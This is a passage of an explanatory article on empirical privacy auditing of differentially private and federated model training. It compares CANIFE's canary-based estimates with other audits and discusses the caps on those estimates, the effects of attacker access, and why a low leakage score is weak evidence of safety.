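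CANIFE was also tested on a Shakespeare model trained without differential privacy. The readings stayed at the test's upper limit throughout, and in one measurement the attack made no errors, which gives an infinite ε̂. The attack clearly detects the canaries when no noise hides them. Stock and colleagues' hand-written GPT-2 canary showed a similar contrast between training with and without noise.

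In the private runs, CANIFE's readings started low, then rose and levelled off within about one pass through the data. Every round used the same amount of noise, so the theoretical ε per round did not change. The readings probably rose because the canaries improved. On Sent140, the design procedure reduced the canary's loss by 97% on average over whole runs, and by 99% after the first 1,000 rounds. In runs without noise, attack accuracy also rose with model accuracy. A low reading early in training is therefore weak evidence that those rounds are safer.

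Detection also became slightly less accurate with more clients in a round, since each client can shift the score a little. But the overall empirical ε was lower with fewer clients per round, presumably because each client then took part less often.

### Using CANIFE outside a simulation

The Shakespeare experiment used more than twelve practice rounds for every round of training, which is practical with simulated clients but not with customers' phones. Maddock and colleagues suggest instead designing a new canary in each ordinary training round, computing its score, and leaving the canary out of the model update. The company could then pool the scores from many rounds. The researchers expect the results to remain stable as the model changes, because the readings were fairly stable after the first pass through the data.

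They also suggest testing several canaries in the same round. But in *Detectability without Interference*, a study of audits that plant many canaries in a single training run, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) found that one canary can affect another's score, especially if the two are similar, which makes both harder to detect. They therefore design canaries to be close to orthogonal to one another as well.

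The design pool is another weak point. Maddock and colleagues always drew it from the same benchmark's test set, so it closely matched the clients' data. They found that its size mattered little but did not test a pool from a different source. A company that cannot see its customers' emails would have to use public text. If that text is a poor match, the canary will be less orthogonal to the real updates and the reading will be too low. Maddock and colleagues expect public data for the same task to be good enough. If the company knows nothing about the clients' data, they suggest using differential privacy to collect statistics about it or to generate synthetic examples.

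Clients in the experiments also made only one pass through their own data per round, whereas real systems often use several. With several passes, the canary's update no longer follows a single gradient. The attacker could optimise the canary through all the passes, but this may take too much computing power, so Maddock and colleagues recommend designing the canary for one pass and using it even when clients make several.

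Each measurement gives one ε̂ for one kind of attacker. Maddock and colleagues propose designing several canaries with different amounts of public data and computing time. The company could then see how ε̂ changes as the attacker gets stronger, and use the highest value as its worst case.

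## Does a low CANIFE reading mean that little has leaked?

In CANIFE's experiments, the theoretical ε for a single round was four to five times the empirical ε. Some of that gap may come from the small number of practice rounds.

### What 100 practice rounds can show

About half of the 100 practice rounds include the canary, so the attacker's smallest possible nonzero error rate is 1 in 50, or 2%. At that rate, the ratio in the formula for ε̂ is about 49, and its logarithm is 3.89, the highest finite reading. Even the Shakespeare model trained without noise had a reading close to this cap.

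Suppose a round uses σ = 0.423, the noise level in the CIFAR-10 test, and the canary's update is exactly orthogonal to all the others. The attacker has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are 2.36 standard deviations apart. The exact ε for this round works out to about 7.6 at δ = 0.01. Since the reading can't exceed 3.89, even a perfect attack would give a reading of only about half the exact ε.

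The full 7.6 appears only at a very strict threshold, where the attacker answers "present" in about 2% of the rounds with the canary and about five per million of the rounds without it. Measuring a false alarm rate that low would take hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. At a threshold that gives one false alarm in 50 rounds, the same perfect attack would detect about 62% of the canaries and give a reading of 3.4. Maddock and colleagues write that their measure would essentially match the DP limit if the attacker faced no practical constraints. At this noise level, matching the limit would also take far more than 100 rounds.

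The gap also depends on δ. Maddock and colleagues use δ = 0.01 for the empirical figure but do not state the δ behind the theoretical figure for a round. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact ε in this example is about 12.3, and a perfect attack would show a more than threefold gap. They also do not give σ for the runs with the four- to fivefold gap, so readers cannot tell how much of that gap is due to the cap. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for each reading, and in some rounds the upper end is infinite, so the reading sets no upper limit on leakage.

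The cap also limits the overall figure, because CANIFE converts each reading into a noise multiplier. At δ = 0.01, the maximum reading of 3.89 corresponds to a σ of about 0.77. The accountant would therefore treat a model trained with no noise as if it had a moderate amount.

### A comparison with a stronger attack

Andrew and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared CANIFE with their own audit. They add canary clients that don't train on data. Each one picks a random direction and sends it as its update, scaled to the clipping length, in every round it joins. After training, the auditor computes the cosine of the angle between each client's direction and the final model's parameters.

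If a canary took no part in training, its cosine follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of parameters. The auditor fits a second bell curve to the cosines of the canaries that did take part, and calculates ε from the two curves. This method needs only one training run, and its estimate has no cap because the auditor fits curves instead of counting errors. To model an attacker who sees every update, Andrew and colleagues take each canary's largest cosine across all rounds and compare it with the largest cosines of canaries that never took part.

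Sablayrolles and his coauthors first checked the method on single noisy releases, where the exact ε is known. In simulations with a million parameters, the estimates averaged 10.0, 2.96 and 0.99 for true values of 10, 3 and 1.

For the comparison, they trained a small network with σ = 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They ran CANIFE every 100 rounds, with 100 scores each time. The table shows averages over 50 runs.

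| Method | ε |
|---|---|
| CANIFE | 0.88 |
| Lower bound from an attack with 1,000 random-update canaries | 1.82 |
| Andrew and colleagues' estimate | 6.8 |
| Theoretical limit | 34.5 |

The lower bound includes an allowance for chance, so the true ε should be at least 1.82 and CANIFE's figure is too low.

Andrew and colleagues offer several explanations. CANIFE estimates each round's noise from what is effectively a lower bound on that round's ε, which biases the overall figure downwards, and the number of trials limits how high that figure can go. Its canary is orthogonal to updates from held-out data, which may differ from the updates in the round being tested. Their objection about how real servers select clients does not apply here, because this comparison selected clients as the accountant assumes.

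The cap alone may explain the shortfall. Even if every round had given the highest finite reading, 3.89, the estimated σ would be about 0.77, almost four times the real noise. For one pass through Fashion-MNIST's 60,000 images in batches of 128, the RDP formulas then give an overall ε of about 1.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. By this calculation, no set of finite readings could have brought CANIFE up to 1.82, however good its canaries were.

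CANIFE's low reading is partly defensible because its attacker chooses only data, while the attacker behind the 1.82 chooses the whole update. Differential privacy covers both attackers, so 1.82 is a fair lower bound on ε, but it does not prove that a canary made from data could be detected as easily. Customers' updates come from data too, so a company that trusts the software on its phones has good reason to use CANIFE's narrower test.

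The estimate of 6.8 may also be wrong. Andrew and colleagues say they cannot rule out an overestimate and that their figure is not a formal bound. In another experiment they estimated 382, which must have been too high because the theoretical limit was 300.

### How much depends on access

That experiment used a word-prediction model trained on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 341,000 clients who each took part once. Andrew and colleagues estimated ε for an attacker who sees every update and for one who sees only the final model:

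| Noise multiplier σ | Theoretical ε | Estimate from all updates | Estimate from the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

An attacker who sees only the final model seems to learn very little, even when the theoretical ε is 300. The estimates rose sharply when the same canaries took part two, four or eight times, so the low estimates may not hold for people whose phones contribute repeatedly.

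Later audits of image classifiers show a similar difference. Many use a method that Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski introduced in 2023. The auditor plants a random half of a large set of canaries, trains the model once, and guesses which canaries were in the training data. A high share of correct guesses is evidence of a high ε.

In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a theoretical ε of 8 and obtained a lower bound of 6.65. Their auditor inserts gradients directly and sees the noisy gradient at every step, which is close to the access the DP proof assumes. An attacker with that much access can detect most of the privacy loss the proof permits, so in this case, at least, the proof cannot be very loose.

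In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited the same type of network on the same dataset, also with a theoretical ε of 8. Their auditor can only add images to the training data and inspect the final model. The best average lower bound on ε in their main experiments was 0.73 for a model trained from scratch and 1.21 for one first trained on public images.

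Part of the difference between 6.65 and 0.73 is real protection, because most outsiders never see the gradients. But better canaries had already raised the score to 0.73. With ordinary training images as canaries, the same audit gave only 0.41, or 0.69 with public pretraining. Boglioni and colleagues improved the images with metagradients, which measure how changing each pixel would affect the final model. They looked for images that a model predicts well if it has trained on them and badly if it has not. CANIFE, by contrast, optimises a canary for a single round.

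These canaries, designed on a small network trained without differential privacy, still worked on larger models trained with it. A reviewer suggested a simpler method, making the canary's gradient as long as possible, which did even better on CIFAR-10. The final model may therefore leak more than anyone has measured.

Another part of the difference comes from the statistical method. In Agrawal and colleagues' setting, two earlier one-run methods gave lower bounds of only 4.70 and 3.33. Those methods reduce each canary's score to a yes-or-no guess, while Agrawal and colleagues add up each canary's signal over the whole run and fit bell curves to the totals. Their bound is valid only if the totals follow such curves, which their checks support. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the earlier methods fall short of the theoretical ε even for a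 single release with Gaussian noise, where that ε is known to be exact. They close the gap with a better analysis of the same guesses.

A tighter audit also catches more mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues planted three errors in training code that was supposed to guarantee ε = 8:

| Error | True ε | Lower bound | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise set for half the clipping length | 21.98 | 15.8 | 9.4 |
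| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.12 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.88 | 16.2 | 9.4 |

A lower bound above 8 shows that there is an error. The best earlier method gave a reading of 6.7, which would have looked reassuring, so it did not detect the extra training steps.

### Canaries for language models

Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that developers have underestimated leakage because they planted canaries made of random tokens. Their own canaries end in a token rare in the training data or, in the strongest version, one the developer has just added to the model's vocabulary. In one small model trained without differential privacy, they detected 49.6% of the canaries ending in a new token, compared with 4.2% of those made of random tokens, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

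They then fine-tuned GPT-2 with a theoretical ε of 4. The auditor planted half of 1,000 text canaries and saw only the probabilities the final model gave to text, roughly the access an ordinary user might have. New-token canaries gave a lower bound on ε of 1.01 at 99% confidence, and random ones gave zero. This audit also has a cap, since even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would give a lower bound of only 2.99.

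The result also depended on how often the model trained on each planted canary, which was about 100 times in the main audit. When it trained on each one about once, with the noise adjusted to keep ε at 4, the audit detected nothing. The company's emails may be closer to the second case, but because the audit is so sensitive to its settings, a zero is weak evidence that they are safe.

### Replacing a record instead of removing it

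CANIFE compares rounds with the canary to rounds without it. Suppose a stranger already knows that a customer's email was in the training data and wants to know which of two card numbers the email contained. The relevant comparison is then between two datasets that both include the email but with different card numbers.

Replacing a record can change training more than removing it. If the two versions of the email produce gradients of length C in opposite directions, swapping them moves the sum by 2C, while removing one moves it by C. A guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record therefore implies a weaker guarantee for replacing one, with 2ε and a larger δ. A direct calculation usually gives a value below 2ε.

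In *Beyond Membership* (2025), Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested whether this difference shows up in practice. In their most extreme test, the auditor designs the whole dataset so that only the replaced record has any gradient, and sees the noisy gradients. The measured leakage exceeded the add/remove ε and came close to the limit for replacement.

They also tested a more realistic auditor, who replaces one record with a crafted image, a mislabeled image or a carefully chosen real image, and sees only the final model's outputs. When they fine-tuned the last layer of an image model on 500 pictures, leakage could again exceed the add/remove ε, particularly when each step used a large share of the data. When they trained a different model from scratch on shopping records, replacing a record did not push the measured leakage above that ε, but inserting gradients directly did, even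 when the auditor couldn't see the intermediate models. Each estimate in these tests required 2,500 training runs.

The Opacus accountant calculates the add/remove ε, so neither the theoretical nor the empirical ε in Maddock and colleagues' experiments limits what an attacker can learn by comparing two versions of a customer's data. The reconstruction bound from Stock and colleagues still applies, because its p0 is the chance of guessing the secret when the email is left out.

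### The case against trusting a low score

Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines argue more generally in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics* that a low risk score is hard to interpret, because it can mean either that the method is safe or that the measurement is poor. They study synthetic data, artificial records meant to resemble a real dataset without exposing anyone in it.

In their experiments, they successfully attacked every combination of dataset and algorithm they tried, including many that open-source metrics would have rated "safe" at their default settings. The attacks worked much better with canaries chosen to suit the dataset and the algorithm, which supports designing canaries, as CANIFE does. But no single attack was best in every case, so they recommend running many, whereas CANIFE uses one.

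Haney and colleagues expect a skilled person attacking a system by hand to outperform even a good automated suite. They also cite research showing that one-run audits can miss attacks that an audit with many training runs would catch. They conclude that such metrics show only a minimum risk, and that limiting the risk still requires a formal guarantee such as differential privacy.
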